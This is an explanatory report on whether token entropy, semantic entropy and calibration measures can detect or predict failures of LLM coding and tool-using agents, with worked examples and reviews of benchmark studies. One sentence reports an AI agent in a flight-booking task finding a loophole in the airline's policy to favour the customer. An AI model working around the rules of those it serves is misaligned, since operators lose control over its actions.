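# Whether Single-Model Entropy Measurements Predict Agent Failures in Real Deployments

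## Entropy, agents and what it means to predict a failure

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Anyone with access to those probabilities can estimate how uncertain the model was as it wrote. Researchers first used these estimates to flag doubtful answers to single questions. Companies now run the same models as agents, which work through long tasks by calling tools, and it is much less clear that the estimates show when an agent has failed or is about to fail.

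Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe a task to expose a new dark-mode setting in qutebrowser, an open-source web browser. Before the patch was written, an agent with read-only access to the repository put the chance of success at 45%. It named the biggest risk as getting the exact key that Chromium, the underlying browser engine, expects. After a coding agent on the same underlying model wrote the patch, a reviewing agent read it and put the chance of success at 82%, remarking "logic seems sound", but the patch failed.

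Both percentages came from asking a model for a number. A maintainer reviewing the failed patch might wonder whether the coding agent's token probabilities spread out as it wrote the faulty lines, and whether someone watching them could have known to hold the patch back.

### What entropy measures

Suppose a model is completing a line of code and there are only three possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Using natural logarithms, this is about −0.11 for the most likely token and −3.00 for each of the others. Its negative measures how surprising the token that appeared was.

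Token entropy is the average surprise over everything the model might have written at that point, weighted by probability:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

For the three continuations above, H is 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150, or about 0.39 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). H would be ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, for four equally likely options, and zero if one token had all the probability.

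Surprise and entropy can differ on the same token. If the sampler picks one of the 0.05 options, surprise rises to 3.00 while entropy stays at 0.39. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) therefore distinguishes them, using "token confidence" for the probability of the emitted token and "predictive entropy" for the spread of the whole distribution.

A patch has hundreds of tokens, so their entropy values need condensing. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, take the mean over the tokens of each reasoning step. A mean can hide a single uncertain token. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between four options at one token of a 200-token step, which gives 1.39 nats, and is certain at all the others. The step's mean entropy is only 0.007 nats, yet the uncertain token may be the identifier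 that breaks the program. Some studies therefore also average only the most uncertain tenth of the values.

Entropy is also difficult to measure because many interfaces return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and some return none. *HepUKE* (2026), a paper on agents for particle-physics analysis, calculates entropy from the top 20 tokens and adds one term for the remaining probability, treating all other tokens as one. If the top 20 cover 98% of the probability, that term adds about 0.08 nats. Combining tokens can only lower entropy, so the result is a lower bound on the true value.

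Entropy measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, not whether the code works. A model can be nearly certain of the next token because the surrounding file is full of similar lines, even if all of them are wrong for the present purpose. Any link between entropy and failure therefore has to be established empirically.

### Agents, trajectories and the formal definition

An agent is a language model working in a loop, which *GRUET* (Liang, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes turn by turn. The model reads the task and the history so far, then writes, as text, a chain of reasoning that ends in an action. Software parses that text into a command, executes it and returns an observation, such as the contents of a file or an error message. The reasoning and observation join the history, and the next turn starts. The run stops when the model issues a designated final action or reaches a cap on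 turns. The software around the model is called the harness, and the full record of a run is called its trajectory.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. This limits what token probabilities can reveal, because a harness that cuts off a long file or kills a slow command can make a run fail without increasing the model's entropy.

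The same guide distinguishes an agent's closing message from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. A booking agent can announce a reservation that does not exist in the database. In SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark built from real GitHub issues, the outcome is whether a patch fixes the failing tests without breaking any others. Pass/fail labels are sometimes wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing one flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. Labels like this will make an uncertainty signal look worse than it is.

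*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) offers a general definition of uncertainty for a whole run. Each turn i has an action Aᵢ, an observation Oᵢ and an environment state Eᵢ. The state contains the interaction log, which the agent can read in full, and the condition of the system's database, which the agent sees only through tool calls. Each action depends on the previous state and observation, each observation depends on the action and the current state, and a fixed rule updates the state.

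Let U be any non-negative measure of uncertainty, entropy for instance. Step-level uncertainty is then U for one turn, given the turn before. Trajectory-level uncertainty is U for the run taken jointly. With entropy as the measure, the total splits into a sum:

U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ ( U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ) )

The term U(E₀, O₀) covers the task and the user's opening request. In the sum, the action terms come from the model, and the observation terms come from users, files, databases and test suites. Token entropy measured on the model's own output captures only the action terms. Oh and colleagues used the agent's model to estimate the uncertainty of a simulated user's messages, but the estimates differed substantially from the values given by the model that wrote them. Most studies therefore report only part of the formal total as an agent's uncertainty, usually the average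 action term.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes averaging as one case of a general method, which computes a value for each step and then applies an operator such as the mean, the maximum or the last value. The choice of operator can reverse a ranking. For example, a five-step run with entropies of 0.10, 0.15, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.15 has the same mean as a five-step run that stays at 0.30. The first run is three times as uncertain as the second by the maximum, but half as uncertain by the last value. The sum, which the formula above uses, also ties these two runs, but it grows with length, so fifty steps at 0.10 would score as more uncertain than either.

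The operators also differ in when they can be computed. Liang and colleagues list the first turn, the last turn, an opening or closing share of turns, the most uncertain share, and all turns together. A first-turn score is available almost immediately, but a last-turn score is available only after the agent has finished, when it is too late to interrupt it.

### What "single-model" rules out

A single-model measurement uses only the model whose work is being judged. Examples include token entropy, a probability that the model states when asked, and the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states. Disagreement among several samples from the same model also counts, including semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning before measuring their spread. Semantic entropy often uses a small language-inference model to do the grouping, but that model only determines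 whether two answers mean the same thing, not whether either is right.

The restriction excludes signals from a second model. In an example from *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), Llama-3-8B wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B then reads that answer without generating anything and assigns the token "1942" a low probability, which serves as the warning. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) likewise compares answers across a small group of models, because one model can repeat the same wrong answer in every sample. The restriction also excludes human review and tests run on the finished patch.

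The qutebrowser reviewer counts as single-model because it used the same underlying model as the agent that wrote the patch. The classification is less clear when an agent runs tests during its own work and reads the results. The model's later uncertainty then reflects outside information, and a good score at the end of the run may be due more to the tests than to the model alone.

### Correlation, detection and prediction

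"Uncertainty predicts failure" can mean at least three things, and evidence for the weakest often gets cited in support of the strongest.

The weakest claim is that uncertainty correlates with error, meaning that failed runs have higher uncertainty on average. Oh and colleagues include this in their definition, requiring expected uncertainty to be lower for runs with higher reward. If failures averaged 0.32 nats and successes 0.30, with both spread from 0.1 to 0.6, the score would meet this requirement but be nearly useless for deciding about any particular run.

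Detection is more demanding because the score has to separate failed from successful finished trajectories well enough for someone to act on single cases, such as by holding a patch for review or starting over. The score also has to be useful given the other checks available by then. A coding agent's finished patch, for example, can be run against a test suite, so an entropy score is useful mainly where the tests cover too little or are expensive to run.

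To predict a failure, a score must work on a partial trajectory, while there is still time to save money or prevent damage. If an agent edits a production database, a warning at the final step may arrive after the harmful command. Li and colleagues explicitly distinguish detection from prediction. In their web-research tasks, the best signal reaches a mean AUROC (a measure of ranking, worked through below) of 0.85 at completion, but no signal exceeds 0.60 at the halfway point. Even the halfway result is slightly optimistic for practical use, because an operator watching a live run does not know how long it will last.

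### Scoring the score: ten invented runs

The ten invented runs below illustrate the measures that researchers use to judge an uncertainty signal. The third column gives a probability of success, using a crude rule that assigns 0.9 to any run with entropy below 0.25 nats and 0.5 to the rest.

| Run | Mean token entropy (nats) | Probability of success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.9 | success |
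| 2 | 0.10 | 0.9 | success |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.9 | failure |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.9 | success |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.9 | success |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.5 | success |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.5 | failure |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.5 | failure |
| 9 | 0.42 | 0.5 | success |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.5 | failure |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. Among the failures, run 3 has higher entropy than two of the successes, runs 7 and 8 each have higher entropy than five, and run 10 has higher entropy than all six. The failure therefore has the higher entropy in 18 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be calculated from raw entropy without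 the third column. Estimates from small samples are imprecise. Kaddour and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.58 for one reviewing agent on 100 tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.70.

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and observed success rates, so measuring it requires the third column. To calculate expected calibration error, the runs are sorted into bins by probability. The error is the average gap between each bin's average probability and its success rate, weighted by the number of runs in the bin. Runs 1 to 5 have a probability of 0.9 and an 80% success rate, while runs 6 to 10 have a probability of 0.5 and a 40% success rate. Both gaps are 0.1, so the expected calibration error is 0.10.

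The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and here it is 0.21. That figure means little on its own because the Brier score depends heavily on how often runs succeed. The Brier skill score, which *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses to grade forecasts of real events, compares it with the score from always predicting the base rate. Six of the ten runs succeed, so a constant forecast of 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The skill score is 1 − 0.21/0.24 = 0.125, so the predictions are slightly better than the constant forecast. On the tasks where Kaddour and colleagues' Gemini agent succeeded 22% of the time, a constant forecast of 22% would have a Brier score of 0.17, which looks good even though the forecast contains no information about any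 particular task.

Selective prediction accepts the runs with the lowest uncertainty scores and withholds or checks the rest. Accepting runs 1 to 5 raises the success rate from 60% across all runs to 80% among those accepted. It also withholds two good runs, 6 and 9, and accepts run 3, which failed. A threshold low enough to exclude run 3 would accept only runs 1 and 2.

### A calibrated score can be empty

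If every value in the third column is replaced with 0.6, all ten runs fall into one bin. Its average probability and success rate are both 0.6, so the calibration error is exactly zero. But every pair of runs is tied, so AUROC is 0.5, and the Brier skill score is zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives this example as the reason for reporting AUROC alongside calibration error. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) notes that a constant equal to the base rate is calibrated by definition.

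*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, on finite data, always forecasting the base rate can achieve a lower measured calibration error than honest, informative forecasts. This is partly due to sampling noise. If a forecaster correctly gives one run an 80% chance of success and that run is alone in its bin, the measured gap is 0.2 when the run succeeds and 0.8 when it fails. A constant forecast puts every run in a single bin, where the noise averages out.

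Splitting the Brier score into its parts shows what a score contributes. The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus the unavoidable uncertainty of the task. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, so lower is better, and resolution is how far the success rates in the bins spread around the overall rate. For the ten runs, this gives 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21. The constant forecast has zero for both reliability and resolution, so its Brier score is 0.24.

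This happens with real models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared the stated confidence of small Qwen2.5 models with the agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 factual and mathematical questions. After recalibration, stated confidence had about half the calibration error of sample agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but also half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064), because it clustered near the base rate of 28%. Always predicting the base rate would give a Brier score of about 0.20. Relative to that baseline, stated confidence has a skill score of roughly 0.15 and sample agreement roughly 0.28, so a team choosing by calibration error alone would have picked the weaker signal.

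The opposite fault, good ranking with poor calibration, is much less serious. Suppose a score gives every run that succeeds a 0.02 probability of success and every run that fails a 0.01 probability. Those probabilities are absurd, but the score is still an excellent filter because it ranks the runs perfectly, and a little past data is enough to rescale it. If a score doesn't separate successes from failures, no monotone rescaling can make it do so.

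### Missing knowledge and ambiguous requests

Entropy can be high because the model lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the request has more than one reasonable reading (aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the input). *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) illustrates ambiguity with the question "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't name the sport. A precise question about an obscure fact is unambiguous, but the model may not know the answer. An ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user what they meant, while missing knowledge is a reason to search, call a tool or hedge.

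A single entropy value cannot distinguish an ambiguous question from a gap in the model's knowledge. If the user could equally likely have meant any of four leagues, the entropy is 1.39 nats, the same as for four equally likely guesses at a date. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) separates the sources by clarifying the question and measuring again. In one test with Llama3-8B, average uncertainty on questions classed as ambiguous fell from 1.87 to 1.18 after clarification, and the drop was smallest where the model simply lacked knowledge.

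The mixture makes errors harder to catch. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a formal result showing that measures based on consistency between answers are guaranteed to track missing knowledge only when the input is unambiguous. It also cites experiments in which these measures fell to near chance on ambiguous questions. Ambiguity is also hard to detect and subtract. The best detection method that Nahum and colleagues tested, which uses possible readings of the question and ignores the answers, reached an average AUROC of 0.63.

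The mixture is worse for agents because at many steps several actions are equally good, which Oh and colleagues call "solution multiplicity". A coding agent may open the test file or the source file first, and may name a variable "count" or "total". Entropy rises at each of these choices even though neither option puts the task at risk.

Entropy can also be low when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. An agent could fail such a task through no fault of its own. If its model habitually saves scripts in a different directory, it will write that path with very little entropy.

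## Token entropy as a test of generated code

Code is good for testing entropy because running a program against a test suite is a mostly reliable way to tell whether it is correct. But the test is also difficult, because a wrong program can look like ordinary code.

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, by Ravishka Rathnasuriya and Wei Yang, gives the example of two solutions CodeLlama wrote for the same task. One compares every pair of elements and passes the tests, while the other compares only neighbouring elements and fails. The average token confidence (the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote) is about the same in both. Loops that compare neighbours are common in real code, so the failing version can be wrong without containing any token that the model gave a low probability.

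### What raises token entropy

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), a study of written-out reasoning, found that just over half of all tokens had almost no entropy (below 0.01 nats), while only a fifth had more than 0.672 nats. The high-entropy tokens were often words like "however", "since" and "thus", where the reasoning could change direction. Fragments of source code were typically among the tokens with the lowest entropy.

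Entropy is just as uneven within code. *EARL* (2025) measured more than 210,000 tokens of code that describes digital circuits. Over 80% had entropy below 0.15 nats, and the highest-entropy tokens were those that control timing, conditions and the movement of data. This is encouraging for using entropy to test code, because a wrong choice at those tokens changes what the circuit does.

But many high-entropy tokens aren't important choices. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the tokens used to plan the next move in a solution made up less than 10% of high-entropy tokens. Most of the others reflected variation in phrasing. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a correct token in code can have a low probability because other tokens would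 be equally correct, or because the syntax or formatting is rare in the training data.

Familiarity also affects entropy across a whole program. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) had two models write the same seven operations in six representations, including CUDA (Nvidia's widely used language for graphics chips) and TVM IR (a compiler's intermediate format). Mean entropy was higher in TVM IR than in CUDA for every operation and both models. A fixed entropy threshold would therefore flag more programs in the less familiar format, whether or not they were wrong.

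Still, entropy has some link to defects. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) cites earlier work by Ray and colleagues, who found higher entropy in defective code than in correct code, and by Sharma and colleagues, who found that generated code with higher entropy was less often correct. Both findings are correlations across many programs, not tests of whether entropy can detect defects.

### Mean, maximum and the least certain tokens

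Mean entropy can hide the one token that matters, so some studies look at the highest token entropies instead. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) argues for this by citing what it calls token fragility, meaning that one wrong operator or index can break a whole program, whereas a wrong word in a paragraph usually leaves the meaning recoverable.

The maximum, which keeps only the most uncertain token, has the opposite weakness, because a harmless choice of variable name can determine its value. This is more likely in longer programs. If 1% of harmless tokens have entropy above 1 nat, independently of one another, a correct program of 50 tokens has about a 40% chance of containing at least one such token, and a correct program of 300 tokens has a 95% chance.

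One compromise is to average only the most uncertain tokens. Rathnasuriya and Yang average the most uncertain tenth, while *Code Is More Than Text* averages the top five. Both methods average five tokens for a 50-token function, but a tenth of a 600-token program is 60 tokens, enough to dilute one decisive value again. Lin and colleagues vary the number by sorting the token probabilities and finding where the curve levels off.

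### The Calibrated Entropy Score

One of the most careful attempts to turn token entropy into a usable score was made on short answers to questions, a more favourable setting than code. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) combine the mean and maximum token entropy into the Calibrated Entropy Score.

The method first collects answers already known to be correct and pools the entropies of all their tokens. This gives a reference function F₀(z), the share of pooled tokens with entropy no higher than z. For a new answer, the method looks up both the mean entropy and the maximum entropy in this function and takes the geometric mean of the results:

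CES = √( F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy) )

If an answer's mean entropy is at least as high as that of 80% of the reference tokens, and its maximum is at least as high as that of 98% of them, its score is √(0.80 × 0.98), or about 0.89. Higher scores are more suspicious. Converting entropies to percentiles puts every model on the same scale from 0 to 1, which helps because their normal entropy levels differ. A second version needs no labels and pools all the answers, assuming that most of them are correct.

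Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question-answering benchmarks, including factual questions, reading comprehension and arithmetic word problems. Another language model judged whether each answer was right. Across the 80 model-benchmark pairs, the unlabelled version had an average rank of 6.29 among 17 methods, compared with 6.16 for the best method. That is a good result for a method that needs only one pass through the model, since several of the others needed ten sampled answers per question.

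The AUROCs are lower than the ranking might suggest. For Llama-3-8B they range from 0.568 on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, to 0.792 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. For GPT-4o-mini they range from 0.621 to 0.744. Averaged over the eight benchmarks, the combined score beats plain mean entropy by only about 0.005 for Llama-3-8B and 0.004 for GPT-4o-mini.

Villani and colleagues also prove that false alarms and missed errors become exponentially rarer as answers get longer. The proof treats token entropies as independent draws from one distribution, which they acknowledge is only approximately true. The guarantee is also weak at realistic lengths. For an answer of m tokens, a vocabulary of d tokens and a threshold g above the normal mean entropy, the bound on the false-alarm rate is exp(−2mg²/(ln d)²). With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and g of 0.1 nats, the bound doesn't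 fall to 5% until the answer reaches about 20,700 tokens, while the experiments capped answers at 256 tokens.

The evaluation used the same answers to build the reference function and to measure AUROC, which could inflate the results. The inflation is probably small, because the version without labels did as well as the version with them. None of the benchmarks involved writing code, which is a bigger problem for this report.

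### Seventeen signals on four code models

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested programs generated for three benchmarks by four code models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder. All four models expose their token probabilities. HumanEval+ has 164 tasks and MBPP+ has 378. Each task is to write a short Python function, and the tests are stricter than in the original HumanEval and MBPP. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that draw on 139 software libraries. The models passed 34% to 78% of the tasks in HumanEval+, 46% to 71% in MBPP+ and 6.5% to 24% in BigCodeBench.

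The paper computed 17 uncertainty signals for each task in HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Seven of these, including mean entropy, came from the token probabilities of a single program. The rest came from comparing up to ten samples or asking a language model to judge the code. Across eight pairings of model and benchmark, the best signal in each had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696. These figures are slightly inflated because the best signal was chosen after seeing the results, and it differed between pairings. Entropy alone had an AUROC between 0.524 and 0.639.

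Six other signals used only the prompt, before the model had written any code, so they could reflect a hard or vague task but not a mistake in the program. One of them, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, had an AUROC for CodeLlama of 0.69 on HumanEval+ and 0.47 on MBPP+. A team that validated this signal on HumanEval+ would have gained nothing from using it on MBPP+.

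The table shows the average token confidence in passing and failing programs.

| Model | HumanEval+ (pass / fail) | MBPP+ (pass / fail) | BigCodeBench (pass / fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.962 / 0.956 | 0.925 / 0.919 | 0.943 / 0.956 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.951 / 0.943 | 0.944 / 0.938 | 0.913 / 0.909 |
| OpenCoder | 0.956 / 0.948 | 0.924 / 0.922 | 0.936 / 0.934 |
| QwenCoder | 0.947 / 0.935 | 0.901 / 0.881 | 0.897 / 0.920 |

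Some of these gaps are statistically significant but too small to be much use. CodeLlama's gap on HumanEval+ is 0.006, about half a standard deviation, so the two groups of programs overlap heavily. The least certain tenth of tokens separates the two groups somewhat better on HumanEval+ (0.703 against 0.651 for CodeLlama) but hardly at all for OpenCoder on MBPP+ (0.550 against 0.542).

On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and QwenCoder were more confident when they failed. The gap is larger among the least certain tokens, where CodeLlama's confidence averaged 0.602 in passing programs and 0.730 in failing ones. Its confidence on these tokens also varied about twice as much across failing programs. That would fit a mix of ordinary failures and highly predictable ones, such as boilerplate or near-empty functions, but Rathnasuriya and Yang don't break the failures down by type. QwenCoder's pass rate roughly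 matches DeepSeek-Coder's on the two simpler benchmarks but is 8.2% on BigCodeBench, against 20.6% for DeepSeek-Coder, so something other than difficulty, perhaps its output format, may explain some of its failures.

### Keeping only the most certain programs

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested selective prediction, which is closer to how a team would use the score. They ranked the programs by certainty, kept the top 10%, 25% and so on, and checked how many of those passed.

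On MBPP+, selecting the programs each model was most confident in raised the pass rate for some models. CodeLlama's pass rate rose from 46% overall to 66% in its most confident tenth of programs, and QwenCoder's rose from 66% to 80% in its most confident quarter. DeepSeek-Coder's rose only slightly. OpenCoder, which had the highest overall pass rate, stayed at 71% in the top tenth and fell to 67% in the top quarter. A tenth of MBPP+ is only 38 programs, so the top-tenth figures could easily be off by ten points or more.

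On BigCodeBench, none of the programs in the most certain tenth passed for either CodeLlama or QwenCoder, whether they were ranked by confidence or entropy. Passing programs were rare for both models (75 and 94 out of 1,140), but a random tenth would still have contained about seven from CodeLlama and nine from QwenCoder. Even in CodeLlama's most confident quarter, no programs passed, while a random quarter would have contained about 19 that did.

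A team that knew about the reversal could invert the ranking. But it would need labelled results from its own tasks to detect the reversal, because the same two models showed the normal ordering on MBPP+.

### Instruction tuning and recalibration

Instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests, changes entropy without reliably making it more informative. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared the base and tuned versions of two models on MBPP+. In OpenCoder's failing programs, tuning cut average entropy from 0.475 to 0.240 nats and raised average confidence from 0.869 to 0.922. Its passing programs shifted by a similar amount, so the AUROC of entropy rose only from 0.492 to 0.524, well within sampling error.

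DeepSeek-Coder also became more certain about its failures, yet its entropy became more informative. The AUROC rose from 0.442, which is worse than chance, to 0.567. The improvement is probably real (95% interval 0.044 to 0.208), but the final figure is still poor. A threshold that a team tuned on one version of a model may accept far more failures after an update, and the team can't assume that the ranking has stayed the same either.

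Recalibration turns a raw score into a probability of success by fitting a curve to past results. Rathnasuriya and Yang tried Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve, and isotonic regression, which allows any curve that only rises or only falls. They used five-fold cross-validation, fitting each curve on 80% of the programs and testing it on the rest.

Platt scaling cut the Brier score for CodeLlama's average confidence from 0.459 to 0.248 on MBPP+ and from 0.856 to 0.061 on BigCodeBench. But always predicting CodeLlama's overall pass rate would give the same scores to three decimal places, so the Brier skill score was only about 0.001 in both cases. The highest skill score in the experiment was 0.041, for QwenCoder's least certain tokens on MBPP+. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) gives 0.05 as the level that forecasters conventionally regard as desirable.

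The results for the least certain tokens of CodeLlama and QwenCoder fit the reversal on BigCodeBench. Platt scaling reached a skill of 0.017 and 0.016, while isotonic regression stayed at about zero. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, which can slope downwards and so give a lower probability of correctness when confidence is higher. Isotonic regression can't do this in its usual setting, which only allows the curve to rise.

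Two other remedies also fell short. Rathnasuriya and Yang drew 50 programs for each MBPP+ task, but CodeLlama still failed to solve about 90 of the 378 tasks, and the other models failed on roughly 45 to 57. They also told the models to write code only when more than 95% confident and otherwise to reply "I don't know". In the example they describe, OpenCoder was asked for code that checks whether a number is a difference of two squares. Instead of declining, it wrote code that checks for a sum of two squares. The other models also tended to write code rather than decline.

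Hidden states looked more promising than token entropy. In CodeLlama and QwenCoder on HumanEval+, failing programs had more dispersed hidden states than passing ones in many of the middle and later layers. Rathnasuriya and Yang treat this result as exploratory and don't build a detector from it. Entropy also doesn't seem to help much in choosing which hidden states to read. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) used entropy to select the tokens whose hidden states a probe reads, and found no consistent gain over a probe that reads a single fixed token.

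### Larger and newer models

All of these results come from small models writing single Python programs, and larger models behave somewhat differently. *Code Is More Than Text* tested five open models, mostly with 14 to 32 billion parameters. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three Gemini 2.5 models on 1,055 Python problems, 386 Java problems and 270 SQL database queries. Both papers compared scores averaged over all tokens with scores based on the most uncertain tokens. The table gives some of their AUROCs.

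| Study | Model and task | All tokens averaged | Most uncertain token(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code Is More Than Text* | Qwen3-14B, introductory APPS problems | 0.694 | 0.813 |
| *Code Is More Than Text* | Qwen3-14B, MBPP | 0.526 | 0.570 |
| Bouchard and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python | 0.582 | 0.770 |
| Bouchard and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, SQL | 0.528 | 0.623 |
| Bouchard and colleagues | GPT-4o, Python | 0.760 | 0.768 |
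| Bouchard and colleagues | GPT-4o, Java | 0.644 | 0.653 |

An AUROC near 0.8 is clearly better than anything Rathnasuriya and Yang found, so their maximum of about 0.70 isn't a general limit on token entropy. The most uncertain tokens also outperform the average over all tokens fairly consistently. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, average entropy is only slightly better than guessing, while the entropy of the single most uncertain token gives a useful ranking.

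Size alone doesn't explain the better results, because Qwen3-14B scores 0.813 on APPS, a collection of competition-style problems, but only 0.570 on MBPP. *Code Is More Than Text* also reports that giving this model the correct pseudo-code raised its MBPP pass rate from 54% to 98%. The model could evidently write the code once it had the right plan, so most of its failures came from choosing the wrong approach or misreading a brief task description. A model can have low token entropy while writing code for the wrong plan.

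How well the test works also depends on the programming language. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL's constrained syntax keeps token confidence high whether or not the query is right, and that Java's boilerplate leaves less for an uncertainty signal to detect. Their Python problems also vary widely in difficulty. Harder problems tend to need longer programs, which have more chances of an entropy peak, so the score may partly measure difficulty. That is still useful for deciding what to review, but it wouldn't help much in choosing between two attempts at the same problem.

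Uncertainty in a program's comments can be a misleading sign of errors. For Qwen3-14B, *Code Is More Than Text* found an average AUROC of 0.716 from the code tokens alone and 0.375 from the comments alone, so uncertain comments tended to accompany correct programs. Yet using all the tokens gave 0.728, slightly better than using the code tokens alone.

Results for other recent models are much worse. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used the average log-probability as a baseline for seven models on four benchmarks. The baseline's AUROC was below 0.5 in 17 of the 28 combinations and never exceeded 0.621. For GPT-4.1-mini it ranged from 0.447 to 0.604. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because Ren and colleagues averaged the score over many samples and counted a task as solved if any sample passed. That tests whether the score can identify tasks the model can't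 solve, not whether it can judge one finished program. They also used only the average, which is the weaker summary in the table above.

Larger models may also need different thresholds. *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* (Gamal Eldin, 2026) reports mean entropy of 0.33 to 0.36 nats in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 0.10 nats in the 70-billion-parameter version, on the same set of physics questions. Mean entropy was about the same for easy and hard categories, even though accuracy was lower on the hard ones. Gamal Eldin concludes that entropy can't flag errors at all, but category averages can't establish that, because entropy could still be higher for wrong answers than for right ones within each category.

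The newest models in these comparisons date from 2025. Ren and colleagues note that providers of the most capable closed models often withhold token probabilities, so it is hard for outsiders to repeat the test on the models that companies now use as coding agents.

Agents also spend much of their time editing existing files, where most of the output may repeat existing code. Lin and colleagues studied this kind of work with 14 open models of up to 70 billion parameters, on bug fixes, security fixes and changes requested by reviewers. Earlier research had found that recalibrating an average over all tokens gave nearly every bug fix the same probability of success. In their own tests, the probability of the least certain token consistently gave the best-calibrated results. However, they judged correctness by whether the code matched a reference solution or passed static checks, without running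 it.

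## Semantic entropy and disagreement between samples

Token entropy rises whenever a model has several ways to write the same thing. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping sampled answers by meaning and measuring the entropy over the groups.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses the question "What is the capital of France?" to show how entropy over wordings can overstate a model's uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94 nats, even though the model now gives Paris a probability of 0.9. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers together lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

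### From samples to a score

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) start by sampling ten answers at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how often the sampler picks a token other than the most likely one.

The next step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers count as having the same meaning only if each entails the other. "On 1 October 1998" entails "in 1998" but not the reverse, so those two don't match. The software attaches the question to each answer before comparing them, since "Paris" on its own doesn't assert anything. It then takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If an answer matches, it joins that group; otherwise it starts a new one. Kuhn and colleagues used a language-inference model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge entailment,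 while Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5.

The next step is to estimate each group's probability. One method adds up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in the group, adjusted for length, and rescales the totals so that they sum to one. The other uses the share of sampled answers in the group. This second method does not require token probabilities, so it also works on closed models, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

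Semantic entropy is then the ordinary entropy formula applied to groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over all groups c.

If ten samples fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230, or about 0.80 nats. The entropy is zero if all ten samples fall into one group, and reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if all ten have different meanings.

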